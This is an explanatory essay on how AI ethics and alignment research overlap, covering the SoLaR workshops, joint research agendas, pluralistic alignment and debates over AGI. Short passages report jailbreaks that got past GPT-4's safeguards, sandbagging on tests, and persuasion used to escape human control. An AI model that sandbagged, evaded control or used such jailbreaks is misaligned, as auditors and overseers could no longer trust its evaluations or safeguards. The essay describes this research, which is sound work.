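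The procedure has limits, which came up in the discussion. It assumes someone has some control over the system and already knows which losses matter. It is hard to apply to a chatbot because people can ask almost anything and get almost any answer. Rismani also thought security methods were usually better suited to deliberate harm.

The assumption about control is awkward for many alignment researchers, who worry about systems that people could not control. A diagram of who controls such a system would be wrong where it mattered most. The assumption about losses is awkward for ethics researchers, who would ask who drew up the list. If nobody consults the people at risk, the analysts may leave out what those people stand to lose, much as designers leave features out of an objective.

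### The session at FAccT

Thirteen people organised a participatory session called "What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?" at FAccT in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024. Andrew Smart of Google Research was listed first, and the team included Rismani and Joshua Kroll, who had been co-authors in 2022. The organisers wanted to make room for established fields, including systems safety engineering and labour studies, that had received less attention than alignment and existential risk. Labour studies is relevant because people label training data, moderate model output and step in when automation fails, so a safeguard can depend on whether they have enough time to do the job.

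The organisers took a harder line than Lazar and Nelson had. Their abstract, published by FAccT, describes a research programme on "current, actual, societal harms" that treats AI safety as a social, organisational, political and cultural problem, and "not as a technical or mathematical problem". Lazar had called for deep technical work alongside an equally robust understanding of incentives and power after the Stanford workshop, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. Hadfield-Menell's argument from a theorem fits Lazar's description much better than the organisers'.

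The abstract still includes technical work, since it also lists connecting technical tools with social risks as an aim. But none of the organisers came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which had both been represented at Stanford. Alignment researchers did take part elsewhere on the programme, where Hadfield-Menell and Lazar helped present a tutorial on AI agents.

### Which meanings alignment researchers accepted

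Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) gives the term its broadest meaning, that a technology's safety depends on organisations, labour, social conventions and power as well as on its design. Few people in either group would deny this, and accepting it commits them to very little. According to ICML's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, a speaker at a 2024 workshop used "sociotechnical" more narrowly, for safety tests that consider who uses a system and why.

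Some alignment researchers used the word "sociotechnical", or the idea, for concerns of their own. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, who helped organise the first two SoLaR workshops, argued that safety is not a purely technical problem because it is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so companies have too little reason to pay for it. Krueger used "safety" to mean reducing the risk of human extinction. Critch (2024) argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, posted on the Alignment Forum, that no technical field is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. Researchers could accept both arguments without consulting marginalised communities or studying discrimination.

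Hadfield-Menell and Ganguli went further towards the ethics researchers' position by accepting that the public should help decide what an AI system aims for. Their support is significant because they worked on the technical methods, but two speakers invited to discuss sociotechnical safety are not a representative sample of alignment researchers. Ganguli's project gave the public a say over a model's principles but not over the company. Safety engineering had less visible support, and Rismani's was the only Stanford talk devoted to it.

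The claim that AI safety is not a technical problem was the hardest for alignment researchers to accept, because it would leave most of their work outside the field. At least one organiser of the FAccT session, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had been Hadfield-Menell's discussant at Stanford, did not want to exclude their concerns. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press, May 2025), Kasirzadeh argued for keeping unlikely catastrophes "on the radar" while giving priority to risks that people can already measure and reduce.

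That month Lazar led a retreat on sociotechnical AI safety on the Australian coast. MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus* gives the retreat's working definition of AI safety as understanding and mitigating severe risks from advanced AI systems, especially those that operate with significant autonomy from human oversight. Most alignment researchers could have accepted this definition. It differs greatly from the FAccT organisers' focus on current harms, although both meetings used the same name.

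## What joint research agendas did organisers and participants publish?

No SoLaR meeting is known to have issued a report or research agenda in its own name. SoLaR's 2024 website has the speakers, accepted papers and call for submissions, but no such document. People who organised or spoke at the workshop helped write agendas elsewhere, and five of these, published in 2023 and 2024, cover at least some of both groups' concerns. Two of the five came out before SoLaR first met, so they can't have resulted from it.

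SoLaR's organisers were most involved in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). Six of its 42 authors organised at least one of SoLaR's NeurIPS meetings, including Usman Anwar, who led both the paper and the workshop. Four more organisers commented on the paper, according to its acknowledgements. These ten are more than half of the 18 people who ran SoLaR at NeurIPS, but they do not include Su Lin Blodgett, the only organiser with a post in a FATE group.

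Blodgett instead co-wrote *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), which shares no authors with the other agenda. Its other authors include Margaret Mitchell, a panellist at SoLaR in 2024, and Sara Hooker, who moderated the panel in 2023. The paper developed from two workshops for thirty experts and a session at FAccT.

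Two organisers of the 2024 meeting, Yejin Choi and Liwei Jiang, co-wrote *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). David Krueger co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues), which began mostly in conversations at a 2023 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre in Berkeley. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) has the weakest link to SoLaR. All its authors worked at Google DeepMind and none organised SoLaR, although they thank Rida Qadri, who spoke there a year later.

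| Agenda | Published | Authors | SoLaR organisers among them | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues | June 2023, later revised | 31 | Blodgett | Seven kinds of impact to test in a model, five in society |
| Weidinger and colleagues | October 2023 | 13 | None | Three layers of evaluation and a survey of existing tests |
| Sorensen and colleagues | February 2024 | 12 | Choi, Jiang | Three kinds of pluralistic model and three of benchmark |
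| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | 42 | Anwar, Saparov, Chan, Foerster, Choi, Krueger | 18 challenges and 214 research questions |
| Curtis and colleagues | 2024 | 14 | Krueger | 15 research proposals |

### The same mistake in two settings

All five agendas bear on the problem that the harm a model does depends on who uses it and where, which nobody can solve by testing the model on its own. Suppose a model answers questions about drug doses and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A company sells it to hospital pharmacists, who notice nine in ten of the mistakes, and also offers it in a free app, whose users notice one in ten. Out of 10,000 answers in each setting, 200 are wrong. The pharmacists miss 20 and the app's users miss 180. A test of the model alone would show 98 per cent accuracy for both products.

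Solaiman and colleagues divide the effects of AI into two groups. The first can be measured in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it. These effects include stereotypes, unequal performance, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The second group, which includes misplaced trust and the concentration of authority, appears only among people and in society. For example, an evaluator could test the base system to learn whether a medical model makes more dosing mistakes in Bengali than in English, but would have to study patients to learn whether they rely on it too much.

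For overreliance on text, however, they mainly suggest asking a model about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented drug, and seeing whether it declines to answer. This is useful, but it again tests the model, while the 180 missed mistakes depend on the patients.

Weidinger and colleagues deal with this by adding a layer between the model and society. Capability evaluation measures what a system produces, human interaction evaluation studies its effects on the people using it, and systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For the dosing app, the first would find the 2 per cent, the second would find that users miss most of the mistakes, and the third might find that clinics had closed their telephone advice lines because of the app. Evaluators need not finish one layer before starting another. They could run an experiment with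 patients, or study the effects of earlier health apps, while engineers were still training the model.

Solaiman and colleagues think testing a model alone can reveal patterns that are unacceptable in any context, while Weidinger and colleagues treat such a test as an early warning, because context determines whether a capability causes harm. The dosing example supports Weidinger and colleagues' view, but a model that regularly revealed patients' records would be unacceptable in both the hospital and the app.

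In October 2023, few evaluations of generative AI went beyond the first layer to study users or wider society, according to Weidinger and colleagues, who collected every evaluation they knew of that had been applied to these systems. Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent groups of people, 17 per cent concerned gender and occupation, and several benchmarks for discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour.

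Weidinger and colleagues also propose a division of labour. The developer of a model has the main responsibility for testing its capabilities, the company that builds a product from it is best placed to study users, and governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study effects on society. This division makes sense in terms of expertise, but it leaves the company selling the dosing app to count the mistakes its customers miss, using records that outsiders can't see. They add that outsiders may also be well placed to study users, especially where the stakes are high, and that acceptable limits should come from legitimate processes such as expert groups or democratic institutions.

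Ethics researchers gain a good deal from both documents, because a developer who accepted either could not call a product safe after testing only the model. They also gain a way to examine the safety measures. Solaiman and colleagues point out that filters for harmful content can make a system work worse for marginalised communities and suppress words those communities have reclaimed. They recommend measuring unequal performance again after safeguards are added, an experiment researchers from both groups could run.

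These agendas include alignment researchers' capability tests, among them tests for dangerous abilities, but accommodate their longer-term concerns less well. Solaiman and colleagues cover only impacts that are already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. Weidinger and colleagues accept forecasts but acknowledge that some effects on society may remain unknown until after release, which someone who fears losing control of a system would consider too late.

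### Whose judgement defines a good answer

A dose is right or wrong, but many of the app's questions would have no agreed answer. A patient might ask whether to continue a painful treatment that could add a few months of life. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model could deal with such disagreement:

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
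- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a religious tradition or a wish to avoid pain.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. The distributional version of the app would tell some patients to continue and others to stop, in proportion to public opinion. That might suit a simulated survey but not a clinic, and Sorensen and colleagues agree that this kind of pluralism is wrong for settings that need tight control.

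The Overton version seems best for patients, but it requires deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A popular but useless remedy could qualify under the second condition. They allow for extra safety restrictions and warn about false balance, but an evaluator would still have to decide which answers to exclude.

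They also propose benchmarks that score a model by a "jury" of people whose judgements the evaluator records separately. A formula then combines the scores. If n jurors give an answer the scores j₁ to jₙ, one family of formulas gives

w = ((1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much weight the worst-off jurors get. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. Suppose three jurors give answer A scores of 9, 9 and 1, and each give answer B a 5.

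| α | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 4.3 | 5 | B |
| No limit | 1 | 5 | B |

The winner changes at about α = 0.7. Ordinary preference training applies a Borda count by default, but here the evaluator has to write down the rule. The mathematics doesn't determine which α to use or who should sit on the jury. Sorensen and colleagues list the choice of jurors among the questions for further research.

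Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether alignment training makes models less representative. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion surveys with the answers of people in several countries, using a measure of distance that is zero when two sets of answers match. After training, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of LLaMA2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The distance increased in almost all the comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where they weren't sure that the two versions were a proper before-and-after pair.

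Even before alignment training, every model in the test was further from Americans than Japanese people were, and those two groups were only 0.26 apart. Training seems to have made an already poor match worse. The hypothesis was also about internet users in general, while the surveys covered national populations and, for the personality test, a global sample.

The roadmap appeals to alignment researchers because it turns "whose values?" into quantities they can compute. Ethics researchers get an explicit statement of which people a model is supposed to represent, but they may also find that the method narrows their question. An evaluator can choose a jury and measure its opinions without giving any juror a say in whether the company should build the app, and Sorensen and colleagues explicitly leave open whom to align a system with.

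### Looking inside the model and outside it

Anwar and colleagues sort their 18 challenges into three categories. Seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern methods of developing and deploying them, and five are sociotechnical, covering values, misuse, trustworthiness, economic disruption and governance. They describe 13 of the 18 as fully technical. The sociotechnical part has a larger share of the research questions than of the challenges, with 83 of the 214.

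Their chapter on evaluation explains why even the figure of 2 per cent might be wrong. Models are sensitive to the wording of a question. GPT-4's score on a mathematics test rose from 53.9 to 84.3 per cent with special prompts and a tool for running code. The test may also have been in a model's training data, and removing the original source helps little because copies spread across the web. Developers also train models to behave well in familiar tests. ChatGPT showed little stereotyping when researchers tested for it in simple ways, but plenty when they asked it to play a character.

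Some of this material does join the two fields. Anwar and colleagues list testing mostly in English among the reasons evaluations fail, and they cite SoLaR's best paper of 2023, on GPT-4's safeguards in other languages. They add that attempts to measure a model's values will run into the same problems of wording and bias. They also describe a "technical lottery", in which developers give models the values that are easiest to measure, so an engineer's choice of test can decide an ethical question without anyone discussing it. For example, many developers say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but they have concentrated on the first two because honesty is harder and more expensive to evaluate.

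Elsewhere the topics only sit side by side. Three of the questions concern the dosing app:

- How can evaluators avoid the blind spots that come from biases in the research community?
- How should a system's values depend on the context of its use?
- Can users tell how reliable its answers are, and do they get better at it with practice?

These questions appear in three chapters, and no study proposed in the agenda would answer them together. Anwar and colleagues suggest experiments with users on overreliance, including one on whether differently coloured warnings would stop people from ignoring disclaimers. They do not connect those experiments to the scores that developers publish. They admit that putting sociotechnical problems in their own chapter "oversimplifies the interconnectedness" of the two kinds of challenge, but say they did so to make a very long document easier to use.

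The definitions add to the separation. Most of the document defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its developer intends. The chapter on values drops this assumption and discusses whose values a model should have. A researcher who read only the technical chapters could therefore miss the question that most concerns ethics researchers, although the introduction mentions that developers may want something different from everybody else.

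Both groups think behavioural tests are insufficient, but for different reasons. Alignment researchers want to study the model's internals, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave badly elsewhere. Ethics researchers want to study how the model affects the people who use it or live with its consequences. Anwar and colleagues include both arguments. The dosing company would need to observe patients to learn how many of the model's mistakes they miss, and examine the model's internals to assess whether it will start making new ones.

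Alignment researchers also compromised on scope. Anwar and colleagues concentrate on problems that are imminent and "relatively undisputed". Although Krueger is concerned about human extinction, the agenda refers readers to other papers for speculative problems and the most contested arguments about extinction. This probably made it easier for people such as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh to join as advisers. It also let the two groups set aside their disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is.

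### Tests that both groups could use

Curtis and colleagues deliberately looked for overlap between the concerns of ethics and alignment researchers. Their best example is persuasion. A persuasive model could spread misinformation, which worries ethics researchers, and could also use persuasion to escape human control, which worries alignment researchers. One well-designed test would serve both groups. Their whistleblower proposal would also serve both, by extending legal protection to employees who reveal either biased algorithms or deceptive, highly capable systems.

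Curtis and colleagues also want researchers to evaluate the reward models that guide a chatbot's training. Outsiders can probe a company's chatbot for weaknesses, but not a private reward model, which the company may reuse for later systems. They suggest checking whether a reward model's scores stay the same when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. They also ask what a reward model should leave out, because one that learns people's preferences about how others behave may restrict other people's freedom.

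They also propose two ways to study harm that depends on the setting. One is to investigate accidents as engineers do in other industries, with monitoring in place beforehand. An investigator of the dosing app would look at the warning label and the closed advice line as well as the wrong answer. The other is to survey the public regularly about their experiences. One of the teams was already doing this, and found that the share of Americans who had used a language model rose from about 10 per cent in spring 2023 to 18 per cent that autumn. Few users reported harm, although few were using the models for anything risky.

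Curtis and colleagues report that, in choosing the 15 proposals, they dropped ideas that had little support, that nobody was available to write up, or that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. Leaving out the last kind is reasonable in a research agenda, but it removes some of the remedies that ethics researchers care about most. The exchange is also mostly one-way, because the stated aim is to add social context to areas "core to the AI Safety approach". Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the agenda would have benefited from experts in social justice and legal theory.

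The five teams agree that a high score does not show that a system is safe for everyone, and that choosing what to measure, or whose views to count, is a decision about values. Anwar and colleagues cite the work of Solaiman, Weidinger and Sorensen, and the revised version of Solaiman and colleagues' guide describes the DeepMind framework. The teams agree much less about who should act on the results. Weidinger and colleagues want organisations to be able to delay or withdraw a system, and Solaiman and colleagues add that no evaluation can justify a use that violates people's rights, but the roadmap has no comparable rule about when to stop.

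### What later researchers took up

The roadmap is the easiest of the five to trace in later research because other researchers have reused its three definitions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps them and adds a choice of whose judgements define success, which may be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. An evaluator then has to specify both the definition and the group, for example by testing whether a model sets out the answers that patients in Japan judge reasonable. This makes a claim of pluralism testable, though it doesn't settle which group should count.

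*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the steerable kind to organisations, which may want a model to follow their own decision policies. In one of the fields studied, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's policies. A hospital that checked only the app's final answers could miss this difference. The finding bears on Anwar and colleagues' earlier question of whether a model understands the values it expresses or only mimics them.

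*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty. Training on human preferences tends to make chatbots agree with whoever is talking to them. A model might therefore represent many views across a population and still abandon them when one user pushes back. The researchers observed this gap in two leading models. The patient who wanted to hear that stopping treatment was the only sensible choice might soon be told so. A survey-style benchmark with one question at a time would not detect this, so the study extends research on pluralism to the interaction with a user, which is Weidinger and colleagues' middle layer.

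Research on evaluation also moved towards the social sciences. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine learning researchers should borrow social scientists' methods for measuring abstract concepts. Their framework separates the debate about what a concept means from the design of a test for it, so that people without technical training can join the debate. Blodgett is a co-author, and Meera Desai had presented the paper on training data as an archive at the first SoLaR. Chehbouni and colleagues took a similar approach in their paper on language models as judges at the third SoLaR, which addressed a problem that Anwar and colleagues had listed. By then, these subjects had their own NeurIPS workshops, Pluralistic Alignment and Evaluating Evaluations.

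Companies have been slower to change their products. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), standard ways of deploying models still tend to reward a single coherent answer, which obscures disagreement unless an institution commits to preserving it. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer this, since a consistent product is easier to sell and support. Governance is a large part of the agendas by Anwar and colleagues and by Curtis and colleagues, but no paper at SoLaR's 2025 meeting was devoted to it.

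### Should an agenda set priorities?

A sceptic could say that a list of 214 unranked questions is hardly an agenda. Anwar and colleagues describe each question as roughly large enough for a dissertation, so at four years each the list would take more than 850 years of doctoral work. A foundation with money for ten projects would get no help choosing between bias, cyberattacks, job losses and deceptive models, and it probably knew already that they all matter. Without a ranking, researchers can also continue as before, because an alignment researcher and an ethics researcher can each cite the chapter that covers what they already do.

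Anwar and colleagues reasonably defend the breadth of their agenda by saying that they wrote mainly for junior researchers looking for a topic. These readers differ in skills and equipment, so they need a wide choice of problems, along with enough background to begin. The agenda was partly a response to the belief that academics without large computers could no longer do important work. It also contrasts with agendas from AI companies, which favour the companies' own lines of research. The team did some selection, looking for problems that were ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming models.

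Ranking the questions would also have required agreement on how likely the worst outcomes are. Krueger and Kasirzadeh had such different priorities that their team could hardly have produced one ranking unless someone compromised. A shorter document with fewer authors might also have done less to introduce researchers in the two fields to each other's work.

That reply explains why the list is broad, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the list unordered, because researchers can set some priorities without agreeing about catastrophe. For example, Weidinger and colleagues' survey shows where tests are missing, and the scarcity of studies with real users is a reason to fund those first. Curtis and colleagues' example of persuasion suggests another rule, to begin with measurements that both groups would want for their own reasons. A foundation could fund a study of how often people believe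 a model when it is wrong, and either group could use the result without accepting the other's forecast.

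## How did the workshops respond as language models became more capable?

SoLaR's organisers updated their talks and panels much more than their call for papers. Between the 2022 workshops on socially responsible machine learning and the third SoLaR in October 2025, the most prominent new subject changed every year.

| Year | Workshop | New subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SRML and TSRML | Machine learning in general | A talk on bias in vision models |
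| 2023 | SoLaR | Chat models and their safeguards | A talk on universal jailbreaks |
| 2024 | SoLaR | General-purpose AI as a goal | A panel on whether to keep pursuing it |
| 2025 | SoLaR | Agents and concentrated power | Talks on agents in health care and on power-seeking by states |

Two talks by Diyi Yang illustrate the first change. At ICLR's SRML workshop in April 2022, Yang spoke about software that understands dialects. At the first SoLaR workshop in December 2023, Yang asked in the title of a talk whether a language model could be a "cultural interlocutor", or conversation partner.

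Researchers also began attacking the refusals that developers train into chat models. The translated requests in the 2023 best paper got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, according to the abstracts NeurIPS published for that year. Rusheb Shah and colleagues used a language model to write prompts that steered models into playing characters who were more likely to comply. Sicheng Zhu and colleagues generated attacks that read like ordinary text, because filters can catch automated attacks that look like gibberish.

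By the 2024 meeting, researchers were also studying agents, models that take actions such as running code or using websites. Eight of the 71 titles in NeurIPS's list contain the word "agent" or "agents", compared with five for "bias" and four for jailbreaks. Two titles mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If models can do that, auditors looking for bias and safety researchers looking for dangerous abilities share a problem, since both need the model to behave normally during the test.

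SoLaR's call for papers barely changed. The same sentence about the "significant risks and harms" of language models appeared in the workshop's description in all three years. The organisers had already mentioned "LM-based agents" in the 2024 call. In 2025 they reused example papers, the newest of which dated from April 2024, eighteen months before the third meeting. Broad headings such as "risk assessment" could cover new subjects, but an author who took the examples as a guide would have found only a handful about systems that act on their own.

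### The 2024 panel

The organisers of the second SoLaR asked a panel whether it was socially responsible to keep pursuing "AGI-like, more capable and more general-purpose" language models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though there is no agreed definition. The organisers called the question timely because several leading laboratories had made AGI their explicit goal. Earlier that year Yejin Choi, one of SoLaR's organisers, and Yoshua Bengio had sat on a workshop panel called "How far are we from AGI?", according to ICLR's *Panel discussions* (2024).

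The question combined capability, generality and the goal of AGI, which a person could judge separately. A model that detects tumours more accurately is more capable but no more general, while one that also books appointments and writes songs is more general. A company can announce AGI as a goal before its models are close to being capable or general.

NeurIPS lists a video of the discussion between Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune, but no transcript. The positions described here come from the panellists' work and other public remarks, not from the discussion itself.

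Bengio debated a similar question at the World Economic Forum in Davos the following month. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, dismissed the fear that AGI would spiral out of control and described AI as a tool that would do immense good as it became cheaper. Bengio strongly disagreed, according to RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos*. Digital Watch's summary of the session, *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), reports that he called for regulation and massive investment in safety alongside work on capabilities. At Davos a year later, Bengio presented "scientist AI", which developers would train to make honest predictions without favouring any outcome. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) adds that such a system could help guard against other AI systems that deceive people or develop unwanted goals.

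Mitchell's position is clearest in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). Mitchell wrote it with fifteen others, including Andrew Smart, the first-named organiser of the FAccT session on sociotechnical AI safety, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had spoken at the Stanford workshop. Mitchell has also argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents.

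Clune had worked on making AI more capable. In 2024 Clune and the panel's moderator, Jakob Foerster, co-wrote "The AI Scientist", about a system that ran machine learning experiments and wrote papers on the results. That work does not show whether Clune considers the pursuit of AGI responsible.

Bengio and Mitchell object to the race for AGI for largely different reasons. Bengio worries about what will happen if the companies succeed, while Mitchell and her co-authors object that nobody has settled what would count as success.

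### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think that all six already existed and that talk of AGI makes them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same term and assume that they share a goal |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Researchers make claims too vague for any experiment to refute |
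| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one |
| Goal Lottery | A goal catches on because of money or luck rather than merit |
| Generality Debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for |
| Normalized Exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say in the goal |

People can use the term AGI without agreeing on what it means, and OpenAI itself has used two definitions. Publicly, it has defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, defined it as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a chatbot could earn that much from advertising without outperforming people at most work.

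Vague goals also weaken experiments. A researcher who hasn't said in advance what would count against a claim can present almost any good result as a step towards AGI. A related problem is "generality debt", named after "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Engineers normally test a product in the conditions where people will use it, but they can't do that for a system advertised as working in any environment.

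The last trap is the closest to the traditional concerns of FATE research. Current efforts to build AGI need so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it, which gives those companies a large say in the field's goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast this concentrated influence with the ambition to build systems that will affect everyone.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many instead of one, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), which lists the paper among those published at ICML, concludes that a position paper influences research when it gives others something concrete to build on, test or dispute. By that standard, the most useful proposal is to distribute computing more evenly among approaches, because a funder could act on it and others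 could measure the result.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less convincing when they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as an alternative for anyone who still wants a single goal, because that phrase is at least as vague as AGI. They could answer that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets people's needs, but those methods work only after someone has chosen which people and which needs.

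The paper also answers only part of the panel's question, because a laboratory could follow all three recommendations and still build a far more capable model for designing drugs. Anyone who thinks very capable systems are dangerous in themselves needs a further argument, such as Bengio's.

### What a supporter of the goal could reply

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the reply that AGI just needs a better definition, and admit that they can't rule it out. They give credit to a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues to grade systems by performance and generality, which would make AGI a series of levels instead of a single threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that researchers' definitions narrow the range of meanings without removing the ambiguity. It recommends treating AGI as a contested area of research, not a milestone that a winning company can declare.

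Later in 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition based on matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Bengio, David Duvenaud and Andy Zou, all three of whom had taken part in SoLaR by the end of that year. A definition with such varied supporters weakens the complaint that nobody knows what the term means. It may also help people who want to restrict AGI, since regulators have to know what to look for. But a precise definition doesn't show that the goal is worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the term has become so culturally significant that even careful researchers would feed the hype by using it.

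A better argument against giving up on AGI is its potential benefits. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) recounts a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. If this requires a very general system, giving up on AGI might lead to a great many preventable deaths.

Much of the case for pursuing AGI depends on whether the expected benefits require generality. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) favours groups of specialised systems that work together as a more attainable and sustainable way to get the practical benefits people expect from AGI, though it still uses AGI as a reference point for how broad their abilities should be. If specialised systems can provide these benefits, most of the argument from medicine supports better medical tools instead of AGI. *AI Must Embrace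 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also rejects AGI as the field's guiding goal, but replaces it with adaptability, meaning how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. Adaptability is more specific, but it is still a single goal for the whole field, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues advise against.

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether cost will limit progress in language models as it limited the speed of airliners, which stopped getting much faster about sixty years ago because supersonic flight was too expensive for the time it saved. The cost of training the leading models rises about fivefold each year, while the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over two years, a company that kept up with the leaders would pay 25 times as much for training, while one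 satisfied with today's performance would need only an eighth of the computing.

Raffel therefore suggests that developers concentrate on shrinking models that are already good enough. This makes sense for tasks like recipes and routine programming, but is less persuasive for curing cancer, because nobody yet has a model that is good enough for that.

### Power after AGI

Speakers at the third SoLaR addressed both near-term and more distant problems. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke about the safety and ethics of agents in health care, where a system could harm a patient by acting on a wrong answer before anyone checks it. David Duvenaud's talk, according to SoLaR, was titled "Alignment is Not Enough: Anticipating Post-AGI Power-Seeking by Institutions and States".

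Duvenaud explained the basic idea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He said that even if people learn to align AGI with particular individuals or groups, civilisation as a whole could still move towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

Duvenaud argues that competition explains much of why states treat ordinary people well, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. AI that could do all the work and fighting would end the state's dependence on its citizens. Competition would then favour governments and companies that spent less on people, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

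A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages will eventually have fewer skilled workers and less money if it closes the schools, and it will lose revenue within weeks if workers strike. If the revenue came from data centres instead, closing the schools or a strike would hardly reduce it.

One objection is that governments already support many people who produce nothing, including pensioners and people too ill to work. Elections and courts protect them, and those institutions could outlast the need for human labour. If states extended rights mainly because they needed productive citizens, the rights may not last once that need has gone, but they are more secure if moral conviction mattered more.

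Alignment researchers have reason to be interested in this because humanity could lose control in a way that better training methods would not prevent. Ethics researchers have long studied labour, state power and the companies that own technology, and Gebru and colleagues had listed the concentration of power among present harms in 2023. Carlini gives a more recent example, from 2025. When users asked the chatbot Grok about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for the opinion of Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and repeated it. The developers said this was unintended and that they had fixed it. Whatever their views on AGI, both groups could study how much control an owner has over what a chatbot tells millions of people.

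An ethics researcher might still ask why the title refers to power-seeking after AGI when institutions already use much simpler systems against people who can't appeal. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud does at least call for people from different disciplines to work on how AGI could arrive with human interests respected. He says nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path to that outcome.

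### What researchers from Brown heard at COLM

The day before the third SoLaR, Nicholas Carlini gave a keynote at the main COLM conference about whether language models were worth their harms. Carlini works at Anthropic and told readers of the written version to bear in mind the resulting financial interest. Carlini had helped organise the Machine Learning Safety Workshop in 2022.

Carlini compared the two research groups to protesters outside a coal power plant. Some live nearby and complain about the soot, while others live far away and worry about the climate. The protesters have more in common with each other than with people who want the power regardless of the harm. The talk covered both groups' concerns, from rising electricity bills and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to biological weapons and human extinction.

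Carlini gave three reasons for thinking that neither group distracts from the other. Carlini hopes to recruit researchers who make models more capable, not those who already work on another risk. Researchers also can't easily switch problems, because their skills differ. And for now, progress against one kind of harm generally helps with the others. By Carlini's rough count, about 80 per cent of that year's COLM papers were about improving language models, and between 10 and 20 per cent related to safety. If one in eight of the papers on improving models had been about safety instead, the low estimate for safety would have doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

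The third reason is the weakest. A filter that removes soot but not carbon dioxide helps only people living nearby, and a safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus doesn't help someone wrongly flagged by police software. Carlini accepts that the groups' interests could conflict more directly in future, for instance if governments destroyed privacy by monitoring every computer chip to prevent a catastrophe.

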